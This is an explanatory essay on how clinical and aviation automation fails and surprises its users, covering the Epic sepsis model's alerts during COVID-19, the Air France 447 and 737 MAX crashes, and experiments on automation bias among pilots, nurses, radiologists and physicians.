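The pandemic subjected the first version of the sepsis model to a real distribution shift. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first case to 21% three weeks after it. Total daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many.

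Some of this rise came from the mix of patients, not the model, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the patients who remained were sicker on average. If the cancellations had kept away only patients who would never have triggered an alert, alerts would have stayed at 953 a day, equal to about 14% of the smaller number of patients. The other 410 alerts a day need another explanation, such as the many severely ill people arriving with COVID-19. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so it is unknown how many of the extra alerts were false. Even correct alerts may have been of limited use, because hospitals had designed their sepsis response largely for bacterial infections.

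A hypothetical hospital illustrates the effect of a loss of accuracy. It has 2,000 patients, of whom 100 (5%) are deteriorating. Its early-warning model has 80% sensitivity, so it flags 80 of them. The model's specificity is 90%, so it also raises false alarms for 190 of the 1,900 stable patients. About 30% of the 270 alerts are therefore correct.

If a new illness made stable patients look worse than they are and lowered specificity to 75%, false alarms would rise to 475 and total alerts to 555, of which 14% would be right. If the illness instead made deteriorating patients look better than they are, sensitivity could fall to 50% while specificity stayed at 90%.

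| Conditions | Alerts | Correct alerts | Share correct | Deteriorating patients not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 270 | 80 | 30% | 20 |
| Specificity falls to 75% | 555 | 80 | 14% | 20 |
| Sensitivity falls to 50% | 240 | 50 | 21% | 50 |

When specificity falls, the model still flags the same 80 deteriorating patients, but staff may not reach them all. If they have time to check only 270 of the 555 alerts and can't tell which to check first, they will find about 80 × 270/555 = 39 of the 80. This roughly halves the operation's effective sensitivity, even though the model's sensitivity is unchanged. The calculation assumes that staff respond to each alert as they did before, which they may not.

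Nurses will notice when alerts double, as they did in Michigan, but a fall in sensitivity is harder to detect. If the model misses 30 more deteriorating patients, the only visible change is a drop from 270 alerts to 240.

### Failure at every site

The 24 hospitals belonged to four health systems in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri, and their alert rates rose in the same few weeks. The increase was fairly consistent at larger hospitals and more varied at smaller ones. A hospital in trouble would normally ask its neighbours for staff or beds, but those neighbours are less able to help if the same tool is failing there too.

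Suppose three neighbouring hospitals each have a one in 20 chance of a serious tool failure in a given month. If their tools fail independently, all three will fail together in about one month in 8,000 (20 × 20 × 20). If all three use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, they will fail together in about one month in 20. The rate for real hospitals will fall in between, because even different tools may perform poorly on the same new disease.

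Local adjustment should make the second Epic model's errors vary more between sites, but some weaknesses remain common to all of them. Epic advises against using the model's scores in the first hour of a visit if there is no blood count yet, because they are unreliable. In the 2026 validation, 10% to 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that first hour. But a shared model also lets hospitals pool their data to find a fault sooner and then all apply the same fix.

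### Tests on critically abnormal patients

Medical datasets contain relatively few patients in the most dangerous states, so an ordinary test on records held back from training barely covers them. Pias, Afrose and colleagues created artificial test cases to fill this gap in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025). They trained several models to predict from 48 hours of intensive care records whether a patient would die in hospital. They then took records of real survivors with healthy readings and moved one or more vital signs into a critical range. This gave them 177,507 test cases for which, in their judgement, a sound model should report a high risk.

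The models missed 66% of the injuries in these tests. When only one vital sign was critical, a simple logistic regression flagged 37.7% of cases and a small neural network flagged 37.8%. A larger network, which first processed each vital sign separately, flagged 22.4%. That network estimated a 1% to 8% risk of death for patients whose body temperature stayed below 34 °C, but the alert threshold was 22%.

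Some risk estimates moved in the wrong direction. The researchers also varied the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates eye, speech and movement responses. For a patient with full eye and speech scores and a movement score of 3 out of 6, the larger network estimated a 58% risk of death. When they lowered the movement score to 1, which means no movement, the estimate fell to 1%.

These percentages can't be used to estimate how many real patients a hospital's tool would miss. The researchers tested research models built from public data, not a commercial product. Doctors reviewed only 18 of the cases, and the labels for the rest came from published ranges. Many of the cases are also unnatural, since a person whose temperature stays below 34 °C for two days will rarely have otherwise healthy readings. But a clinician would still worry about such a patient, and the models often reported little risk.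 This is good evidence that a model can perform acceptably on ordinary records without having learned basic medical facts about danger.

### Newer and larger models

In the Virginia Tech tests, a larger network didn't help. It had about 153,000 adjustable parameters, 20 times as many as the small one, and did worse on single vital signs. But both networks are tiny by current standards, so the comparison is weak evidence about today's largest models.

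More data does not always help. In Toronto, training on data from all seven hospitals improved predictions overall, but when the researchers fine-tuned a model on growing amounts of data from community hospitals, it became steadily worse at academic ones. The second Epic model is clearly better than the first, but Epic changed the type of model, the definition of sepsis and the use of local data at the same time, so it is unclear which change helped. The validation took place between 2023 and 2025, so it did not cover a shock like the spring of 2020.

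Large language models offer the best reason for optimism. Matthiesen and colleagues acknowledge that these models handle material unlike their training data remarkably well, better than the theory behind their own theorem can explain. They accept that such models might cope with a large class of disruptions, but they expect the most extreme ones to require something more, partly because a human attacker can be inventive. They did not test this expectation. Newer models are probably less brittle in many unfamiliar situations, but how they would behave as early-warning tools in a real crisis is much less certain, since none of these studies tested one.

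### Technical safeguards

One answer is software that compares each new case with the training data and, if the case is too different, withholds the score or warns the user. This works best when the inputs themselves look unusual. The Virginia Tech researchers kept every altered vital sign within the range found in their data, so checking each reading separately would have flagged none of their cases. Checking combinations of readings might have caught many of them, but it would also flag some unusual cases that are harmless.

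Withholding a score also has a drawback, as the second Epic model's first-hour gap shows. Recognising that something is unfamiliar also doesn't determine how to respond. The National Academies describe a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The car's software switched between classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking.

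A second answer is to monitor for drift, or gradual change in the data. A hospital can measure a model's accuracy only after it learns which patients died, so Subasri and colleagues looked for shifts without using outcomes. They ran patient records through a model trained on older data and used a statistical test to compare the outputs from the latest 14 days with those from the earlier period. The method found no shift when they treated the pandemic as a single period, but it did find one in April 2020, during the first wave. A monitor can therefore miss a short crisis if it averages over too long a period, but a shorter period contains fewer patients, which makes real changes harder to distinguish from chance.

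The Toronto team also used the monitor to trigger retraining. In a simulation on past records, the updated model did better during the pandemic than an unchanged one. The best version used the previous 60 days of data, partly to allow for delays in recording outcomes, but that is a long time in a new epidemic. Retraining can also make a model forget older patterns, fit a small sample too closely or learn from decisions that its own alerts influenced.

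Unfamiliar conditions do not always last. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* describes surgical data that changed abruptly and then largely returned to normal after several months. A hospital that retrained its model on data from the first wave might have had to undo the work. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, a German study, reports that nobody could foresee how much the data would change, so any correction had to come afterwards.

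The third answer is to hand control to a simpler system that engineers have verified. On an aircraft, a monitor can check whether the learned controller's commands would take the aircraft outside limits that engineers have shown to be safe. If so, a conventional controller takes over. This protects against bad commands even when nobody knows why the learned controller issued them. But engineers need a good mathematical model of the machine to calculate the limits, and the National Academies say that most robotics problems are too complex for such techniques. The limits may also be wrong if damage has changed how the aircraft flies.

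Hospitals have no comparable equations for a patient, but they can run a few simple rules alongside the model, such as an alert for any temperature below 34 °C, whatever the risk score. These rules take little effort to add and would catch many of the Virginia Tech cases. In Woods's terms they add robustness, because they cover only dangers that someone already knew about. If neither the model nor the rules can detect an illness, a nurse or doctor has to find it by examining the patient, and they may have no signal that the tool has stopped working.

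## What makes an automated system surprise its operators?

Airline pilots struggled to tell what their automation was doing long before machine-learning systems arrived. *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) covered the problem in a handbook on human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) summarised the evidence from interviews, surveys, incident reports and flight simulators.

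Pilots describing incidents asked questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" A mode is a setting that determines what the automation will try to do, such as hold an altitude or descend at a fixed rate. A pilot can select the wrong one, or the computer can change mode in response to its sensors. Either way, the crew has a wrong idea of what the aircraft will do next. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally noticed the mistake when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from their displays. By then they might have little time to correct it.

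Surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide:

- The automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction from its operator.
- The operator's understanding of how it behaves in different situations has gaps.
- The automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

A thermostat acts on its own but surprises few people, because they know its one rule and can feel the result. A flight computer can surprise a pilot because it has many modes, some of which activate so rarely that the pilot may never have seen them outside a classroom.

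Woods and Sarter saw various breakdowns of this kind in simulators. In service they happened only occasionally and usually did no harm, because experienced crews had workarounds and knew which functions to avoid. The workarounds also made design flaws easier to overlook. They are hardest to use in an emergency, because as more goes wrong, the crew has more to monitor and discuss, and must work out what the automation is doing when they are busiest. Woods and Sarter report similar patterns among doctors using computerised equipment in critical care. Patriot missile crews had a similar problem in 2003, when their system classified friendly aircraft as threats.

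When crews got into trouble while using automation, designers often replied that the system had "performed as designed". That was largely true of the software in the three crashes described next. None of the crashes involved a learning system, and engineers had written the relevant rules by hand.

### Air France 447

An Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard (Aviation Safety Network). *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, describes the sequence of events.

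The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. At 2:10:05, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the computers detected that the measured speeds disagreed. The autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched from "normal law", under which the computers prevent a stall, to a form of "alternate law", under which they don't. (An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle, called the angle of attack, and lose lift.)

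The copilots could see these consequences, but no message on their screens identified the cause. Other messages replaced one another quickly and took time to read. The copilots realised that they had lost their speed readings, but neither called for the relevant procedure. The pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, lost speed, and within a minute was outside the conditions in which it could fly safely. The icing corrupted the displayed speeds for about a minute at most. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

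A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. BEA thinks the pilot flying may have believed that the aircraft could not stall, which is true only in normal law, and may have feared that it was going too fast. The flight director, which displays crossbars to guide the pilot's steering, made things worse. The crossbars disappeared and reappeared several times, changing mode as they did so, and at one stage they probably indicated that the pilot should raise the nose.

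Later the warning became misleading. The computers treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, and without valid readings the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he seems to have responded by pulling up, which silenced it. This was an extreme case of weak feedback, because the warning encouraged the wrong action. It probably didn't decide the outcome, since BEA judged that it was already too late to recover by the time the captain returned and heard the warning stopping and starting.

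BEA examined earlier flights that had lost their speed readings and found that other crews had also doubted the stall warning and failed to apply the procedure. Those incidents had seemed minor because the aircraft stayed roughly on course. The surprise was therefore common among crews, but the crash also required the sharp pull on the controls. Neither copilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, which is a different problem from losing a skill through disuse.

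### The 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, according to a summary by Australia's transport safety bureau (ATSB), *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. Indonesia's official report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), gives the full account.

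The Boeing 737 MAX had a new function called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. When a single sensor indicated a high angle of attack during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Mechanics had replaced that sensor on the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed, and the replacement gave readings about 21 degrees too high.

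Once the crew had retracted the flaps, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots could reverse each push with a trim switch on the control column, but doing so also reset MCAS, allowing it to activate again. The captain kept countering it and held the aircraft's altitude, then handed control to the first officer without mentioning the need for constant trimming. The first officer trimmed too little. The force needed on the control column reached 103 pounds, compared with a regulatory limit of 75, and the aircraft dived.

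The pilots had never heard of MCAS. In 2016 Boeing had proposed leaving it out of the flight manual and the list of differences from older 737s, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background, that pilots should not encounter it in normal operation, and that existing procedures covered a failure. In its hazard analysis, Boeing assumed that a crew would respond correctly within three seconds, so it rated an unwanted activation as a "major" hazard. The next level up would have required a more rigorous analysis, which might have exposed the danger of relying on one sensor.

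Experience on older 737s could also mislead a pilot. Those aircraft displayed an alert when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing intended the MAX to have the same alert, but a software error disabled it on aircraft without an optional gauge, including Lion Air's. A pilot who knew the older model could take the missing alert as a sign that the sensors agreed. Pulling back on the column also normally interrupted automatic nose-down trim, but it did not interrupt MCAS.

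A different crew, who also knew nothing about MCAS, had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor the evening before and landed safely. After 12 activations and about 3 minutes 40 seconds, they cut off power to the automatic trim and flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. It helped that their captain had discussed the new sensor with an engineer and that an off-duty pilot in the cockpit pointed out that the aircraft was diving. Still, the flight shows that a crew can survive a surprise without understanding it if they have a general way to switch the automation off. The captain's written report left out both the stall warning and the trim problem, so the next crew had no chance to learn from the flight.

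On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people (Key.Aero, *Ethiopian 737 MAX crash report criticised US and French investigators*). Ethiopia's investigators again blamed repeated MCAS activations caused by false sensor readings (AeroInside, *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thinks a bird probably knocked off part of the sensor. It also points out that four months before the crash, Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every airline flying the MAX. This suggests that a written description alone is a weak defence against surprise, though it doesn't establish what the two pilots had absorbed.

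Boeing updated its manuals and training, but it also restricted MCAS. According to Boeing, the function now operates only if both sensors agree, responds only once to a false reading, and never pushes with more force than a pilot can overcome with the control column.

### What does learning change?

Investigators could trace these surprises to rules that someone had chosen. An engineer had decided what should happen below 60 knots, and Boeing could have described MCAS in a paragraph. Many learning systems cannot be described this way, because nobody chose their rules. When a patient's score jumped on the first Epic sepsis model, the doctor could not look up the reason in a manual, even if it was only the antibiotics the doctor had just ordered. The lack of a written rule matters most when people train before an emergency and when they investigate afterwards. Even a written rule may be of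 little use during an emergency, because operators may have little time to apply it (the Air France crew had about four minutes).

A learning system can also give very different answers to similar inputs. The Virginia Tech network, for example, rated a patient as far safer once movement had stopped. No clinician was using it, so the tests show the behaviour but not its effect on staff. Conventional software can also change its output abruptly, as it did at the 60-knot cutoff, but the engineers who wrote that cutoff knew where it was and could have warned pilots about it. In a learned model, the threshold may lie in some combination of readings that nobody has tried.

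Updates can also surprise operators, because people learn how a tool behaves by working with it and a new version can make that experience misleading. Examples are the missing alert on the 737 MAX, which involved conventional automation, and NASA's F-15, which had a learning network that kept adjusting in flight. In hospitals, the second Epic sepsis model is more accurate than the first, but nurses can't assume that a given score means what it used to. The published comparison of the two versions covers accuracy but not how well staff adjust.

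A hypothetical ward shows why accuracy isn't enough. Of 100 deteriorating patients, the old early-warning model flags 80 and misses 20, all of whom have neurological illnesses. The nurses have noticed this, so they check neurological patients themselves and find 15 of the 20, bringing the total found to 95.

The new model flags 90 of the 100 patients it should, including everyone with a neurological illness. The 10 it misses have lung disease. The nurses have learned to leave such patients to the model, so they find only two of the 10. The model misses half as many patients as before, but the ward as a whole now misses eight instead of five. If the nurses knew which kind of patient the new model misses and again found three-quarters of them, the ward would miss only two or three.

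The size of the improvement matters less to the nurses than which patients it affects. Boeing could describe its changes to MCAS in a sentence, but refitting a model to new data can change its output for almost any patient, and the developer may not have a short list of the differences. A hospital can make one by running both versions on the same past records. It can then show staff the patients on whom the versions disagree, ideally before the switch.

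A tool's limits may also be invisible to its users. For example, a screen may show a pilot which airport the tool recommends without showing what the recommendation leaves out.

### An experiment with airline pilots

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested this with 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, who had a median of 2,500 flight hours. Each pilot flew a simulated Airbus A320 alone and had to decide where to divert in three situations. The researchers divided the pilots into four groups of eight, each with a different version of a tablet tool:

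- The baseline version listed nearby airports with their weather, runways and distance, but offered no advice.
- The recommendation version ranked the airports once an emergency had begun and recommended up to three.
- The continuous version never recommended anything. It ran throughout the flight and highlighted possible problems at each airport in yellow or red, so that pilots could plan ahead.
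- The combined version gave highlights during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The tool scored airports with a formula that the researchers had tuned by hand, so it was not a learning system. But the formula had so many criteria that a pilot would have found it hard to see why one airport scored higher than another. The researchers recorded each decision and how long it took, asked the pilots to think aloud, and interviewed them afterwards.

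In the third situation, Hamburg airport had closed because of a power cut, and the tool recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. Other flights to Hamburg would be heading for Hanover too, but the tool had no data on traffic. When this happened in real life, Hanover filled up. The researchers counted pilots as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without considering traffic.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover and cited traffic | Time saved against baseline after an engine failure |
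|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 119 seconds |

The researchers had told every pilot that the tool ignored anything missing from its table. Six of the eight pilots who received recommendations overlooked the traffic anyway. The two who thought of it had set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options. As in Woods and Sarter's account, a pilot who had really flown to Hanover would have learned of the problem late, and from air traffic control instead of the tablet.

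The groups were very small. Zhang and colleagues estimate that recommendations made over-reliance six times as likely as at baseline, but the 95% interval runs from 0.92 to 39. The evidence that continuous support is safer than recommendations is weaker still. If the two were equally risky, a gap at least as large as six against four would appear by chance about 30% of the time. The measure also makes the baseline group look somewhat better than it should. Two of its pilots avoided Hanover only because Berlin was closer, and they might have overlooked the traffic too. Judged by how many pilots cited traffic, the combined version did as well as the baseline.

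The highlights also caused some bias. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, which the pilots considered harmless, but the tool marked it in red. Several pilots found the colour hard to ignore, and one said it had made Hanover look better.

Advice didn't reliably save time either. After an engine failure, pilots decided faster with any of the three advisory versions than with the baseline, but those given only recommendations were no faster than those given continuous support, because they had to check the recommendations. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, whichever version they had. Those with the combined version decided about 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though the statistical evidence for this is borderline. Many of them had already picked out Casablanca in case of an urgent problem, so the recommendation confirmed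 their plan.

This benefit depended on planning for the right kind of event. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine, during which the aircraft moved, so they had to get their bearings again. Before Hamburg closed, most had prepared for an urgent landing, which did not help them choose a convenient airport when there was no time pressure. This is a serious limitation for resilience, which is tested most by events nobody prepared for. However, each pilot worked alone, whereas an airliner has two pilots, and a second might well have thought of the traffic.

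In the interviews, only three pilots wondered why the tool had made a particular recommendation. Seventeen wanted to know what it took into account, such as whether the flying time to an airport included the approach. A developer can usually answer that question by listing the tool's inputs, even for a learned model. The Hanover result suggests that people easily forget such a list when a recommendation influences them.

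One pilot proposed withholding the recommendation until the crew had made its own decision, comparing this to how a good captain asks for the first officer's opinion before giving their own. In earlier experiments cited by Zhang and colleagues, this kind of delay reduced over-reliance. But users tend to dislike it, and they get no help from the tool while they are deciding.

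## Do people notice when the tool is wrong?

Most of the pilots who saw recommendations in the diversion experiment overlooked something the tool had left out. Larger experiments in medicine have found that people often fail to notice when a tool's advice is wrong. But people also reject a good deal of correct advice, so telling them to trust the tool less can make things worse.

### The Ohio State experiment

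Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University published one of the largest of these experiments in June 2025, according to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025). It was part of a programme called Joint Activity Testing, which examines people and tools together. The participants were 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Every case came with a chart of the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. Participants worked with four versions of the display:

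- the chart alone
- the chart with a percentage showing how likely the AI thought the patient was to need emergency care
- the chart with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
- the chart with both the percentage and the annotations

In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the researchers report that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

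The percentages measure how far the AI moved people's concern, as a share of the gap between their average ratings for emergency and non-emergency patients when they worked alone. Suppose participants without AI rated their concern at 7 on average for emergency patients and 4 for others, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement would raise concern for an emergency patient by 1.8 points, to 8.8. A 100% decline would lower it by 3 points, to 4, their usual rating for a patient in no danger. A decline of more than 100% means they worried less about the emergency patient than they normally would about a stable one.

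The percentages describe the best and worst predictions, so they don't give the tool's average effect. The worst predictions did between 1.4 and 2.3 times as much harm as the best ones did good.

Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even though they drew attention to data that sometimes contradicted it. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo says in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that it "swept everything else away". A plausible reason is that the bar answered almost the same question the nurses had to answer, whereas the annotations left them to work it out. Annotations shown without a prediction helped and harmed in the same way as the prediction, but less.

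The most surprising result is that nurses using the algorithm didn't combine its strengths with their own. Neither the nurses nor the algorithm did better on every case, and the algorithm struggled with some cases that unaided nurses found easy. A team that relied on the nurse for those cases and on the algorithm for the others would have outperformed either alone. But the team would have needed to tell the cases apart, and the follow-up analyses suggest that participants didn't reliably recognise when a prediction was right or wrong.

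Suppose a nurse always moves halfway from their own rating to the tool's, and an emergency patient deserves a 9. If the nurse would say 5 and the tool says 9, the final rating improves to 7. If the nurse would correctly say 9 but the tool says 1, the final rating drops to 5. The researchers doubt that laziness explains why participants shifted toward the tool's rating. They think the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient, though ratings alone can't establish that.

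It is unclear how much of this would happen on a real ward. Students made up 97% of the participants, and the 12 licensed nurses are too few to say much about experienced staff. Participants also couldn't go to the bedside, ask the patient a question or call a colleague. These options would give a nurse more chances to catch a bad prediction, but a nurse with 20 patients may be too busy to use them.

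### Experience and training

Radiologists with years of practice also follow wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to use BI-RADS, a standard scale, to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

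| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists at all three experience levels did about equally well when the tool's suggestion was right, so a manager who looked only at those cases would see no benefit from experience. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to give the right rating, but they still got more than half of those ratings wrong.

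These numbers can't be carried over to a screening clinic. Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, that its error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of tools clinics use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The table also compares only right advice with wrong advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers examined 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marked suspicious areas. On cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking cameras recorded only small changes in gaze, from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations a second and from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds per fixation. Because gaze changed so little, it seems unlikely that the readers simply stopped looking.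 They may have looked at a cancer and judged it harmless because the tool hadn't marked it.

False marks did less harm. Readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% for healthy women whose mammograms the tool had wrongly marked. The tool showed a score beside each mark, and a low score may have reassured readers who would otherwise have been suspicious. Every reader worked unaided first, so practice could also explain part of the gain. Still, readers can inspect and reject a false mark, but the tool gives them nothing to inspect when it misses a cancer.

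Experience seems to help most with false marks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. When the AI wrongly marked one, inexperienced readers rated only 7 of 30 readings as unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating to 19 of 30 with or without AI. The Ohio State researchers, however, write that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes. The tasks may explain the difference, since a specialist who knows what a harmless vessel looks like can check a mark in seconds, while a risk percentage has no particular spot to check.

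Teaching people how AI fails might help them notice its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in how language models work, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half could see the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

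Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. They chose the correct top diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1%. Only three of the six cases contained an error, so if scores on the other three were unaffected, the errors lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points. Using the tool was optional, and about 70% of physicians chose to, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

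A large problem remained after 20 hours of training, but the training may still have helped. The trial had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done even worse.

### Correct advice ignored

The opposite error is to dismiss a tool when it is right. In hospital monitoring, the usual cause is alert fatigue, in which staff who receive many false alerts respond to later ones more slowly or not at all.

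Of the patients flagged by the first Epic sepsis model at the University of Michigan, only about one in eight had sepsis, and doctors had already treated most of those. Only one in 38 flagged patients had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics. If each assessment took ten minutes, staff would spend more than six hours for every patient whose treatment the model might speed up. A nurse with other patients to see could sensibly leave these alerts until last, but some of the patients left waiting would have untreated sepsis.

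Michigan's decision to switch off the alerts in April 2020 did the same thing across a whole hospital system at once, sparing nurses the false alerts but also removing the correct ones. These figures measure the burden of the alerts, not how many correct ones staff ignored. Ignoring a correct alert is also sometimes harmless, because the nurse already knows that the patient is getting worse.

Alert fatigue and automation bias can occur on the same ward. A nurse who has learned to dismiss red alerts may still trust a green icon. The mammography readers behaved a bit like this, rejecting many of the tool's false marks but missing cancers it had left unmarked.

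Experiments measure more directly how often people reject good advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that participants overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was about twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. That ratio depends on how often the AI was right, so it does not by itself show that participants judged the advice poorly. If 80% of the advice had been correct, for example, participants would have rejected 26% of the correct advice and 49% of the wrong advice, which would show some ability to tell them apart.

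Physicians can miss much of the benefit of a strong tool by underusing it. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Clinicians did benefit in the 2026 trial *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, where they included the right diagnosis in their top three in 57.5% of cases with AI and 37.2% without it. GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1% of cases, so the clinicians still achieved only about half of the possible gain.

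People also do not always defer more to a machine than to a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed first readings of 220 women's mammograms, some by other radiologists and some by a commercial AI. They were about twice as likely to correct a wrong reading if it came from the AI. Most of these corrections removed the AI's false marks, but the radiologists also dismissed 13 of its correct ones. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by about as much whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Some apparent faith in machines may just be how people take advice when they are unsure.

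### Explanations and other remedies

A remedy reliably helps only if it makes people better at choosing when to follow the tool, rather than just making them follow it less often. Suppose a tool advises on 1,000 cases and is right in 900. When people reject its advice, they rely on their own judgement, which is right 70% of the time.

| How people use the advice | Correct when the tool is right (of 900) | Correct when the tool is wrong (of 100) | Total correct |
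|---|---|---|---|
| Follow 90% of all advice | 873 | 7 | 880 |
| Follow 50% of all advice | 765 | 35 | 800 |
| Follow 90% of right advice, 50% of wrong advice | 873 | 35 | 908 |

General scepticism about the tool's advice leads people to correct 28 of its errors but also to reject its correct advice in 108 cases. An evaluation that tested only wrong advice would make this look like a success. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, richer interfaces also changed how often participants followed the AI but did not help them distinguish its correct advice from its errors.

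The most popular proposal for helping people notice a tool's mistakes is to have the tool explain its predictions. If an explanation shows that a model diagnosed pneumonia from an irrelevant part of an X-ray, a doctor should be able to spot the mistake. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) tested this on cases of acute respiratory failure, where clinicians had to consider pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. A standard model with explanations improved accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' baseline. Deliberately biased models reduced it by 11.3 points, and explanations didn't significantly lessen that drop.

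Those explanations showed the fault clearly. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says that they explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A doctor would still have to understand that the highlighted area was the reason for the diagnosis, realise that it was a bad reason, and then discard the diagnosis. They could use the prediction without doing any of this.

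Newer language models can write out their reasoning, and the evidence on whether this helps looks better at first. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists on 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. The diagnosis with little or no explanation (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) made no statistically clear difference.

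The researchers attribute the improvement to radiologists catching more errors, but their figures support this only when compared with the list. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed it 30% of the time. Those who saw the bare diagnosis followed it 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether the brief explanation was right. So the reasoning doesn't seem to have exposed many additional errors. It may have helped mostly by persuading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases instead of 75%).

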